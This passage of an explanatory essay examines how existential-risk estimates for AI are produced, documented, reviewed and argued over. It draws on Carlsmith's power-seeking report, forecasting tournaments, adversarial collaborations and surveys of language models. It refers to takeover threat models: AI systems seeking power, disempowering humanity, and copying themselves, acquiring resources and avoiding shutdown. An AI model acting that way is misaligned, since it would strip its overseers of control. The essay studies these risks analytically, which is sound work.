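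Reviewers also raised considerations that Carlsmith had given little attention. Levinstein wanted more discussion of the balance of power between safe and dangerous AI systems, and of people voluntarily handing over power. Nanda thought Carlsmith had treated the decision to release a system too much as a rational weighing of costs and benefits, and had given too little weight to people's biases. Aschenbrenner compared a power-seeking AI system to China, which he described as a very misaligned agent with a huge army and the brainpower of 1.4 billion people. He thought competition generally keeps such agents in check.

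Sometimes a discussion turned a vague disagreement into a testable one. Kokotajlo and Carlsmith exchanged long comments about how soon the technology might arrive. Kokotajlo ended with a probability of about 50% that it would exist by 2030, and Carlsmith with about 20%. If it exists by then, the result will favour Kokotajlo's estimate by 2.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result will favour Carlsmith's by 1.6 to 1. Kokotajlo thought the difference hardly mattered for practical decisions, while Carlsmith thought it might.

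No reviewer could run a comparable test on premise 5. The first group's estimates for it ranged from far below 1% to 95%, and the twelve reviews don't establish which is right. The median of the twelve overall estimates is about 3% and the mean is 17%, but both depend on whom Open Philanthropy invited. Carlsmith explained that it had approached some people because they were known to be more optimistic or more pessimistic than he was. Others were thoughtful people from different backgrounds, or responded to a note sent to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Inviting people with extreme views is a sensible way to collect objections, but it means the spread and average of their estimates can't be treated as a poll of experts.

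The reviewers had also all read Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own. Of the 11 who gave a separate answer for premise 2, four gave exactly his 80%, and Aschenbrenner matched Carlsmith exactly on premises 2, 3 and 4. These reviewers may have agreed with him, or just had no reason to pick another round number. One reader who tried the exercise admitted to having "hopelessly anchored on almost everything in the report".

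Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, chose most of the first reviewers, paid for the second group and judged the 2023 contest. It published estimates far below and far above Carlsmith's, so it did not hide disagreement, but it did influence which kinds of criticism appeared. The first group included few mainstream machine-learning researchers, who were best placed to judge premise 3, which is about how hard it is to train a system that will not seek power. When a reader asked why there were so few, Carlsmith answered that learning how they in particular would react had not been a priority.

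## What documentation and review have critics asked for?

Few estimates of existential risk have had as many reviewers as Carlsmith's. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, examined how researchers had arrived at 67 published figures for 13 kinds of hazard, including asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. About 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

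They sorted the methods into ten types and rated each for rigour, handling of uncertainty, usefulness of its results to policymakers and others, and accessibility, meaning how easily a small research group could use it.

| Method | Accessibility | Rigour | Uncertainty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, for example from our place in human history | High | Very low | Very low | Very low |
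| Past frequencies and simple models | High | Low | Low | Low |
| One person's opinion | High | Low to medium | Very low | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Surveys that average opinions | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Bayesian networks | Low | Medium to high | High | Medium |
| Averages that give some people more weight | Low | Low to medium | Low | Low |
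| Structured elicitation, such as the Delphi method | Low | Medium to high | Medium | Medium |
| Large scientific models adapted to catastrophes | Very low | High | High | High |

A fault tree maps the combinations of failures that could lead to a disaster. A Bayesian network does the same but can handle failures that depend on each other.

The ratings are informal and cover types of method rather than particular uses, so "one person's opinion" includes both Hubinger's ">10%" and Carlsmith's long report. For AI, Beard and colleagues wanted structured elicitation to replace loosely organised surveys. Researchers have since done much of this in the 2022 tournament, the Delphi study of 272 experts and the ransomware panel. These better procedures have not produced agreement, but they have given outsiders more to examine.

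### Figures that researchers keep repeating

Beard and colleagues complain that researchers keep citing badly made estimates when better ones exist. For example, one widely cited estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is higher than most others, and many volcanologists consider it too pessimistic.

An earlier working paper, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), describes its sources in enough detail for a reader to follow one number from paper to paper. In 2008 Martin Hellman estimated the yearly chance of a nuclear war starting from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year, and one of the three did. He then gave a 10–50% chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10–50% chance that this use would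 lead to full-scale war. Multiplying the 6%, the one in three and the two ranges gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year.

Hellman had left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973, apparently to avoid sounding alarmist. Including them would have given five events in 50 years, or a 10% yearly chance of a crisis, instead of his 6%. In 2013 Anthony Barrett and colleagues used the 6% as the highest plausible yearly chance in their model of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, although Hellman had deliberately kept his count low. Beard and colleagues cite Barrett's work on nuclear war as an example of good practice, so even careful researchers can inherit this kind of problem.

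Some critics think people hide their uncertainty and reasoning mainly to protect their reputations, because admitting uncertainty makes them look less credible and showing each step gives others more to attack. David Manheim ran into a related problem when he asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They first disputed that it could happen, so he asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what such a disease would have to be like. By the end, only one still ruled it out, but the experts would not let him quote them. Publishing every participant's name and reasons would make an estimate easier to check, but it could also drive away people with useful knowledge.

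### Four proposals

Rowe and Beard made four proposals for improving estimates:

- **Give the purpose.** A cost-benefit calculation needs an accurate probability, while someone choosing between risks may only need to know which is more likely. People also use rough figures just to agree on a starting point, and others may later mistake these for predictions.
- **Rank the evidence.** Frequencies would usually come first, then structured judgements by several experts, then one expert's opinion, then a guess.
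- **Use structured elicitation more often.** Organisers should choose suitable experts, make sure they can review the evidence and warn them about common biases.
- **Report confidence separately from probability.** The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this. It called 1983–2012 "likely" the warmest 30-year period in 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, with "medium confidence". "Likely" means a probability of 66–100%, and the confidence rating reflects the amount of evidence and how far experts agree about it.

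The ranking is the least helpful of these for AI. Freitas-Groff could count past inventions that had not caused extinction, but a count is no better than an expert's opinion if those inventions are too unlike advanced AI. The last proposal is more useful, because two people who give the same probability may need to revise it by very different amounts when they see the same evidence. Suppose both give an event a 10% chance, but one is as confident as if it had happened in 1 of 10 similar cases and the other as if it had happened in 100 of 1,000. If the event happens in the next case, the first person should move to 2 in 11, or 18%, while the second should stay at about 10%.

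### Baum's reply

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, summarised his response in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He wanted researchers to treat the probability of a disaster and its severity as separate problems. He wrote the probability of an existential catastrophe from some event as

P(catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

where P₁ is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war, and P₂ is the probability that it turns out at least as bad as the threshold for an existential catastrophe. Estimating P₂ requires a different kind of analysis, because it depends on how well the survivors cope. A forum post about the reply, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, adds that nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. It may be unclear, for example, whether civilisation could recover from the death of 99% of the population.

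Baum's formula shows more clearly where Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his work disagree. If the initial event is a trillion dollars of damage by power-seeking AI, P₁ is the product of the first four premises and P₂ is the product of the last two. Carlsmith's estimates give a P₁ of 14% and a P₂ of 38%, while the superforecasters' medians give 10% and 2%. They nearly agree on the chance of such damage, but their estimates of the chance that it would become an existential catastrophe differ by a factor of 19.

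Part of this second gap is ethical, because the superforecasters doubted that permanent rule by AI systems would necessarily be a catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) ask researchers to separate such ethical questions from the analysis of how humanity might go extinct, and to use newer methods of risk assessment. Forecasters can follow the first recommendation by reporting the probability of the event before anyone judges how bad it would be.

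Baum also noticed that the methods that produce the best results are the hardest to use. The ratings for rigour, uncertainty and usefulness support this. If very low counts as 0 and high as 3, a method can score up to 9 across the three. The average score is 1.8 for the most accessible methods, 4.3 for those of medium accessibility and 5.8 for those of low accessibility. The single method with very low accessibility scores 9.

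In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that there is a trade-off but replied that the field could easily do better on both counts. Their original article supports this, reporting that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably and that one hour of training in probability noticeably improved forecasts. Writing down one's assumptions takes even less effort.

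Finally, Baum said that people don't always need a number, because an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He also said that decision-makers often care less about the figure than about what they can learn from the analysis behind it. If so, a probability published without its reasoning leaves out the part they would use most.

### Journals and public reviews

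Thorstad has criticised how people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, publish their research. The movement has produced much of the work on existential risk, and its members often publish in blog posts, forum discussions and reports commissioned by foundations. A journal sends a paper to independent experts, who review it anonymously and can prevent its publication. Reviewers who work for a foundation often share its outlook, may have published little and cannot reject the research.

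Carlsmith's report fits only part of this description. Open Philanthropy chose most of the first reviewers and none could block the report, but four were philosophers and one was Thorstad himself. Their reviews are also public, whereas journals usually keep referees' comments private.

Journals are slow, too. The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research in public, says that economics papers take between six months and ten years to go from working paper to publication. A forecast about AI in 2030 could be out of date by then. When the paper is published, readers learn only which journal accepted it. Suitable referees would also be hard to find, because estimating the probability of AI takeover requires knowledge of machine learning, politics and forecasting, and many people who have studied the question have already taken a public position on it.

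Referees don't catch everything. A researcher at Open Philanthropy who reanalyses published studies, mostly ones without randomised trials, says he finds an important problem about half the time and that the journals seldom seem interested. Publication doesn't settle disputes about inputs either. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in *mBio* the chance that research on modified flu viruses would accidentally start a pandemic, and Ron Fouchier replied in the same journal with his own estimate. According to Beard and colleagues, the two estimates used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

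One compromise is to publish the reviews, as The Unjournal does. It publishes evaluations and ratings of work that may never appear in a journal, and encourages authors to respond. It focuses on economics and social science, so it cannot yet replace expert review of AI forecasts. Authors can also ignore public criticism more easily than criticism from a journal's referees. But when nobody can verify a probability, readers learn more from the objections and the author's answers than from an editor's decision to accept the paper.

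### The LEAP correction

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from LEAP, its standing panel. Panel members had predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios for AI progress as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's prediction was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute reported these figures as the chances the average expert gave to the scenarios themselves, which the panel had not estimated.

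Two readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of them a blogger called titotal, argued that this was a different question. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her average prediction for the panel is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

The institute scored the predictions by squared error, so the first expert's best answer is 26%. If the penalty were the size of the error, her best answer would be 10%. Another expert may be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 26% of people to choose "rapid". He also answers 26%, although his probability of rapid progress is zero.

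The institute had good reason to ask about the panel's votes, because they can be counted and the forecasts scored even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. A researcher there also said that the question was one of many and that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's main findings. Within three weeks of the first criticism, the institute had changed the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

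The answers themselves could not be corrected. One superforecaster said he had misread the question, and others may have done the same, so the average of 23% could mix predictions about votes with probabilities of rapid progress. Titotal suggested asking for both in future. Readers also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that nobody could choose "none of these". The institute defended the design, saying panelists only had to pick the closest match.

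The readers could find the mistake because the report printed the question in full. From the institute's summary alone, they could not have known that 23% was not a probability.

### What a documented estimate should state

Open Philanthropy calls its own standard "reasoning transparency". Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote its guidance in 2017, asks researchers to start with a summary of their conclusions, show which considerations matter most to those conclusions, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. Readers should be able to tell whether a claim rests on months of study or a quick search.

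The researcher Michael Aird has applied some of these ideas to other people's numbers in a public database of existential-risk estimates. It lists who made each estimate, when, for what outcome and over what period, along with his own weighting for quality and whether he has properly read the source. To make the estimates comparable, he converts them to yearly and hundred-year figures. Ord's total existential risk of about 17% over a century becomes 0.19% a year, assuming that the risk is constant.

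The table combines these demands with the problems that reviewers found, and applies them to Hubinger's post on X and to Carlsmith's report.

| What to state | Hubinger's post, 2026 | Carlsmith's report, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI kills all humans, by implication | Permanent loss of power by nearly all of humanity, where this is an existential catastrophe |
| How AI must cause it | Not stated | Systems seek power in unintended ways |
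| Date | Within the next decade | By 2070 |
| Conditions | None stated | None for the total; each premise assumes the earlier ones |
| Method | Not stated | Product of six credences |
| Reasons | None for the number | Detailed for premises 2 to 5, brief for 1 and 6 |
| Uncertainty | A lower bound only | About 0.1% to 40% from low and high credences |
| Outside review | None | Twelve reviews, then 21 superforecasters |
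| Explanation of later changes | Does not apply | None for the rise to more than 10% |

A social media post can't reasonably include all of this, but it can link to a longer document. Readers can learn from Hubinger's number how worried he is, but they have almost nothing to check. Carlsmith's original 5% is much easier to criticise than his later, unexplained figure of more than 10%. A dated list of changes, with a sentence explaining each, would have fixed this.

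A survey or tournament should also publish its exact questions, how it chose participants, how many people declined and how it combined the answers. Anonymous raw data would let other researchers calculate a different average or look for inconsistent answers. Participants' written explanations can show whether two people who gave 5% were thinking of the same thing. LEAP collected 1.7 million words of such explanations in its first three waves.

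### Developers' risk reports

Outside review of an AI company's risk assessments depends on what the company lets reviewers see. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models, acting on their own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk "very low, but not completely negligible" and did not give a percentage. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed an unredacted version and agreed with the assessment.

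This is consistent with the figure of more than 10% that Hubinger, who works for the same company, gave a year later, because the report covered models that already existed, while his estimate covered everything that anyone might build over the next decade.

METR's access let it compare Anthropic's conclusion with evidence that the public could not see. But two reviewers can agree that a risk is "very low" even if one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000. The IPCC avoids this by giving each term a range, such as 0–1% for "exceptionally unlikely". A developer could do the same without claiming to know the exact probability, and a reviewer could then say whether the evidence supports that range.

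## Do careful reasoners arrive at the same number?

A reviewer who has seen all the evidence behind an estimate may still arrive at a different number, and the person who made the estimate may change it later. An estimate has reflective stability to the extent that further thought and exposure to other people's arguments would leave it unchanged. Stability is separate from agreement. Two people could hold stable estimates of 0.1% and 20%, and further thought and discussion would not bring them to agree. A group could also agree on 5% and then all revise it after more thought.

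### Expecting to change one's mind

Carlsmith's response to the superforecasters relied on the rule that a coherent person's possible later estimates average out at their present one. To see why, suppose someone is about to learn which one of several things is true, E₁ to Eₙ, and the answer bears on whether a catastrophe U will happen. By the rules of probability,

P(U) = P(E₁) × P(U given E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × P(U given Eₙ)

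A coherent person who learns E₁ will change their credence in U to P(U given E₁), and likewise for the others. The right-hand side is therefore the average of the credences they may hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

A person might put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and expect to end up at either 40% or 2%. If x is the chance of ending at 40%, then 0.4x + 0.02(1 − x) = 0.10, so x is 0.08/0.38, or about 21%. If they think that chance is 60%, their current estimate should already be about 25%.

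The average of the estimates a person might hold later has to equal their current estimate, but they can often predict which way it will move. Carlsmith explains this in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, using an example from Katja Grace. People in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them, so they put their chance of dying at 8%. After a mile they will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. They should be 80% confident that they will see no sign and raise their estimate, but only to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks that very capable AI will probably arrive, and that it carries a small risk, should expect their estimate to creep up as the technology gets closer.

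The chance that a credence will ever grow k-fold is at most 1/k, for the same reason that few entries to the Future Fund's contest could have deserved its largest prize. Carlsmith applies this limit to Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%. Someone with that credence should think there is at most a 0.01% chance that it will ever reach 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think there is at most a 1% chance that their credence will ever fall to 99%.

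Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. His original credences implied a risk of only about 8% if the technology arrived by 2070. But when he imagined facing machines that outdo humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be "more than 8% scared". His 2022 note, which raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, did not give this explanation. In 2021, he should have thought there was less than an even chance that his estimate would later double. He says new evidence may have justified the increase, or he may just have been wrong before.

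In principle such a mistake can cost money. Suppose someone thinks that catastrophe will have a 20% chance if the next generation of AI turns out to be alarmingly capable. They agree that, if this happens, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. When they see the new system they jump to 50%, and now they have to sell for $30 something they value at $50. (Collecting on the ticket would be difficult.)

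The averaging rule applies only to changes in an estimate that a person expects to endorse. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but that gives them no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith usually trusts his later judgment about AI because he will have seen more by then. A reader who thinks people tend to panic when they meet impressive machines could reasonably disagree.

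The rule also gives little guidance when a person's estimate changes with their mood. On some days Carlsmith can't see how things could go well, and on others the whole argument strikes him as suspiciously specific. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so each day's number reflects the part they have in mind that day. If so, a person's average over many days should be a better guide than any single day's number. Someone who gives 30% on one day in four and 2% on the others averages 9%, and unless they trust one of the moods more, they should say 9% every day.

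### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people can't "agree to disagree". His theorem makes three assumptions about them:

- They have the same prior, meaning they would have given every claim the same probability before seeing any evidence.
- Each has updated coherently on their own evidence.
- Their present credences are common knowledge. Each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

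If all this is true, their credences are equal, even if they have never told each other what their evidence is.

The proof uses the averaging rule. Suppose Ana's credence in U is a and Ben's is b, and let M be everything that is common knowledge between them. Ana could have different private evidence compatible with M, but all of it must lead her to a, since otherwise her credence would not be common knowledge. P(U given M) is the average of her credence over these possibilities, so it equals a. The same argument for Ben shows that it equals b. Because they share a prior, P(U given M) is the same for both, so a = b.

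Two people who share their estimates can end up agreeing on a number higher than either estimate. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 10%, and each privately runs a different test. Each gets a result that is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, and moves to 25%. When they hear each other's number, each can work out that the other also got a bad result. If the tests are independent, both then move to 50%. If they had unknowingly looked at the same test, the right answer would still be 25%.

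Nobody in the debate about AI satisfies all of Aumann's conditions, the most important of which is a shared prior. If two people start from different priors and agree entirely about what each piece of evidence shows, the ratio between their odds never changes. In the table, one person starts at 0.1% and another at 25%.

| Evidence they both see | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 25% |
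| 10 times as likely if catastrophe is coming | 1% | 77% |
| 10,000 times as likely if catastrophe is coming | 91% | 99.97% |
| 10 times as likely if it is not | 0.01% | 3.2% |

In every row, the worried person's odds are about 330 times the sceptic's. Their percentages move much further apart after moderately bad news, and get closer only when the evidence is overwhelming or reassuring.

### Disagreement between peers

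Philosophers have asked how a person should respond on learning that an epistemic peer, someone with the same evidence and equally good judgement, has reached a different conclusion. David Christensen imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill equally. Each works out the share in their head, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The friends have been equally reliable in the past, so Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Adam Elga defends a general version of this position, often called the equal weight view.

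Thomas Kelly disagrees. He thinks that if only one friend did the sum properly, that friend had good reason to believe their answer and the other did not, and that this should still count after they discover the disagreement. He also points out that two people who have both misjudged the evidence don't become reasonable by splitting the difference.

If a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 0.12% and a worried researcher who puts it at 20% were peers, the equal weight view would require both to move a long way. They would also have to decide what halfway means, since the mean of their probabilities is 10% and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. On Kelly's view, whoever had judged the evidence better could stay closer to their original number. But both will think they are that person, and they can't tell from the disagreement who is right.

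Elga's own position allows people to keep their views. On a messy subject, people who disagree about one question usually disagree about many related ones, so neither side regards the other as equally reliable. A sceptic who thinks that long theoretical arguments about the future are nearly always wrong won't treat someone who relies on them as a peer. This describes fairly well how people in the debate behave, but it would also let two stubborn groups ignore each other forever.

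### The adversarial collaboration

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that months of discussion in the 2022 tournament did little to bring the estimates of superforecasters and AI experts closer together. Critics said this might prove little because participants had many other questions to answer, discussion fell off towards the end, and some people may never have heard the case for AI risk from someone who knew it well.

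The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament. They also recruited 11 worried participants, each of whom they expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended most of the worried participants.

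The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for the questions on which their disagreement depended. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

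Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It excluded a permanent AI takeover in which most people survive, so it is narrower than many others.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
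|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but the worried group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Even this reduction overstates how far the two sides persuaded each other. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public had responded to GPT-4 better than they expected, which they could have learned without the debate. One had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that fell outside the definition. Only one gave a reason that seems to have come from the debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting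 one who corrected a typing error.

When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%, so the difference wasn't about whether a few people would survive in remote places either.

### What would have changed their minds

The organisers also measured how much closer a sceptic and a worried participant would expect their estimates to be after learning the answer to a question. In an invented example of a perfect crux, Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think it is 90% if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is. Alice gives it a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so by 2031, when they know whether it happened, they would agree almost completely.

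Participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas, but none that they tested came close to this. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the median pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

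Some of this is unavoidable, because a sceptic at 0.1% can have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, so no question can be expected to move them far. The median sceptic gave METR's finding a 1% chance and would have raised their probability of catastrophe to 1% in response. The organisers also tested most questions one at a time, so they don't know how people would react to several surprising events together.

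For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the typical superforecaster from the tournament came to give extinction at least a 5% chance, the median sceptic's estimate would move to 1%. If three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would move to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mainly treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign that something important has come to light. That is sensible, but each group responded mostly to signs from its own side, much as Elga's account of peers would predict.

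### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were closer when the organisers extended the period to the next thousand years and asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

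Both groups also thought AI would probably surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with sceptics putting the probability at 90% and worried participants at 88%. But when the organisers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the worried participants' was 2045. Many sceptics apparently accept that AI will become very capable and dangerous, but expect the danger to arrive centuries later than worried participants do.

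If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times their estimate for an existential catastrophe by then. They must expect most of the harm to come later, or to be milder than extinction, or both. The 30% and 40% figures therefore don't show that the two sides expect the same harm and disagree only about when it will come. Hardly anyone has a basis for forecasting the year 2900, and many participants said so.

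### An hour at Harvard

The participants in the adversarial collaboration already held firm views. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares studied a less settled audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book. Kestin then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares paired the before and after answers of 89 people, who estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

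The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. How much people changed their answers depended on how much they already knew about the arguments.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
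| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people with more exposure didn't give noticeably higher or lower estimates than newcomers. After an hour of shared argument, they gave lower estimates than newcomers did.

The study followed nobody for longer than an evening, so it can't show whether estimates settle down as people learn more. People who had read a great deal may have kept their estimates because they had already heard everything Soares said, or because they had stopped listening. The "expert" row depends on two people. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, whom they had come to hear and who co-wrote the study. The lopsided result, with 29 people raising their estimates and six lowering them, doesn't prove that anybody was incoherent. All 89 heard the same talk, so one piece of evidence may have surprised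 them all in the same direction.

### Why the estimates stay apart

Experts may disagree because some have too little time or knowledge, and Field (2025) favours a version of this explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, about 10% of those he contacted, and found that their opinions clustered around two views of future AI, as a controllable tool or as an agent that could escape control. Those who saw a tool tended to know less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea at the centre of Thorstad's criticism. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which is about supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

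Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. As in the AI Impacts surveys, scepticism could also be a cause of unfamiliarity. Field also gave each respondent a short text, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news article for comparison, and opinions barely changed after either one.

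The adversarial collaboration is better evidence against this explanation, at least for committed sceptics. The sceptics worked for 80 hours, could list most of the other side's arguments, and ended with an estimate of 0.12%. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the worried group's list of arguments began with the point that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics' version left this out. The same point separates Soares's way of modelling the risk from Carlsmith's, so the sceptics may have missed something important. The project's eight weeks may also have been too short. Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013, and ten years later new language models still surprised him in ways he thought he should have foreseen.

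The organisers picked participants because they disagreed, so the size of the initial gap doesn't show how much AI researchers or forecasters disagree in general. Selection can also explain some of the participants' reluctance to change their minds, because people known for explaining a position well have usually held it for a while. But it can't explain why they came to hold such different positions.

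**Different priors and base rates** are the explanation that best fits the evidence. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. The choice of reference class changed Freitas-Groff's estimates more than a thousandfold, which is more than the difference between the two groups. People whose starting estimates differ that much can accept the same evidence and still disagree, as in the table of sceptic and worried person above.

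The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Sceptics doubted that much can be learned about the future from arguments with many theoretical steps, and wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously. Worried participants gave such arguments more weight. One commenter on the institute's summary replied that the disagreement may have nothing to do with temperament, because anybody who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory. Another answered that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that this one's failure to convince good forecasters is a bad sign. Both points seem right, but a forecaster can't use them to decide how much weight a theoretical argument deserves.

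Differences in people's values seem to matter much less. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI. They compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, the ones that would remain if all the others were settled.

| Type of claim | Share of everything speakers claimed | Share of root disagreements |
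|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Differences in definitions account for the rest of the disagreement. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

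Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check how the disagreements were classified. Podcast guests may also leave their values unstated, though the researchers had the models fill in missing premises. Still, their result matches that of the adversarial collaboration, where people had two months to uncover moral disagreements and mostly found that they disagreed about what would happen.

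Koçak and colleagues hope that evidence can narrow disputes about causes and forecasts, but for AI risk, much of that evidence may come late. For example, no test before 2030 seemed likely to settle whether people can recover from a serious failure of AI control.

### The agreement of 241 language models

Large language models give more similar answers than AI researchers do. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, published in November 2026, the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of AI researchers' answers lay between 0% and 70%.

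Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, and this setting also barely affected their average estimate. At the maximum setting, the upper end of the range they gave was 2.7 percentage points higher than at the medium one. Such stability could mean that the estimate withstands reflection, as it would seem to in a person, or that the number is memorised. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written. They mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and the survey question and its published results may well have been in their training data.

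Some of his results are harder to explain as repetition. Estimates rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and more expensive models are usually more capable. Perhaps more capable models assess the danger more accurately, but they may also have learned more from what worried people have written, and Kauk's data can't separate the two. Estimates from models released after early March 2026 were closer together than those from older models but no higher, which could mean either better judgement or more similar training.

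Similar training also reduces how much 241 answers are worth. If the errors of every two models have a correlation of ρ, the average of n models is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.1, this is about ten. With a correlation of 0.5 it is two, and with 0.9 it is barely more than one. Nobody can measure the true correlation, because that would require knowing the right answer. Close agreement doesn't help to estimate it either, since 241 independent experts who had all found the truth would agree closely, and so would 241 copies of one mistake.

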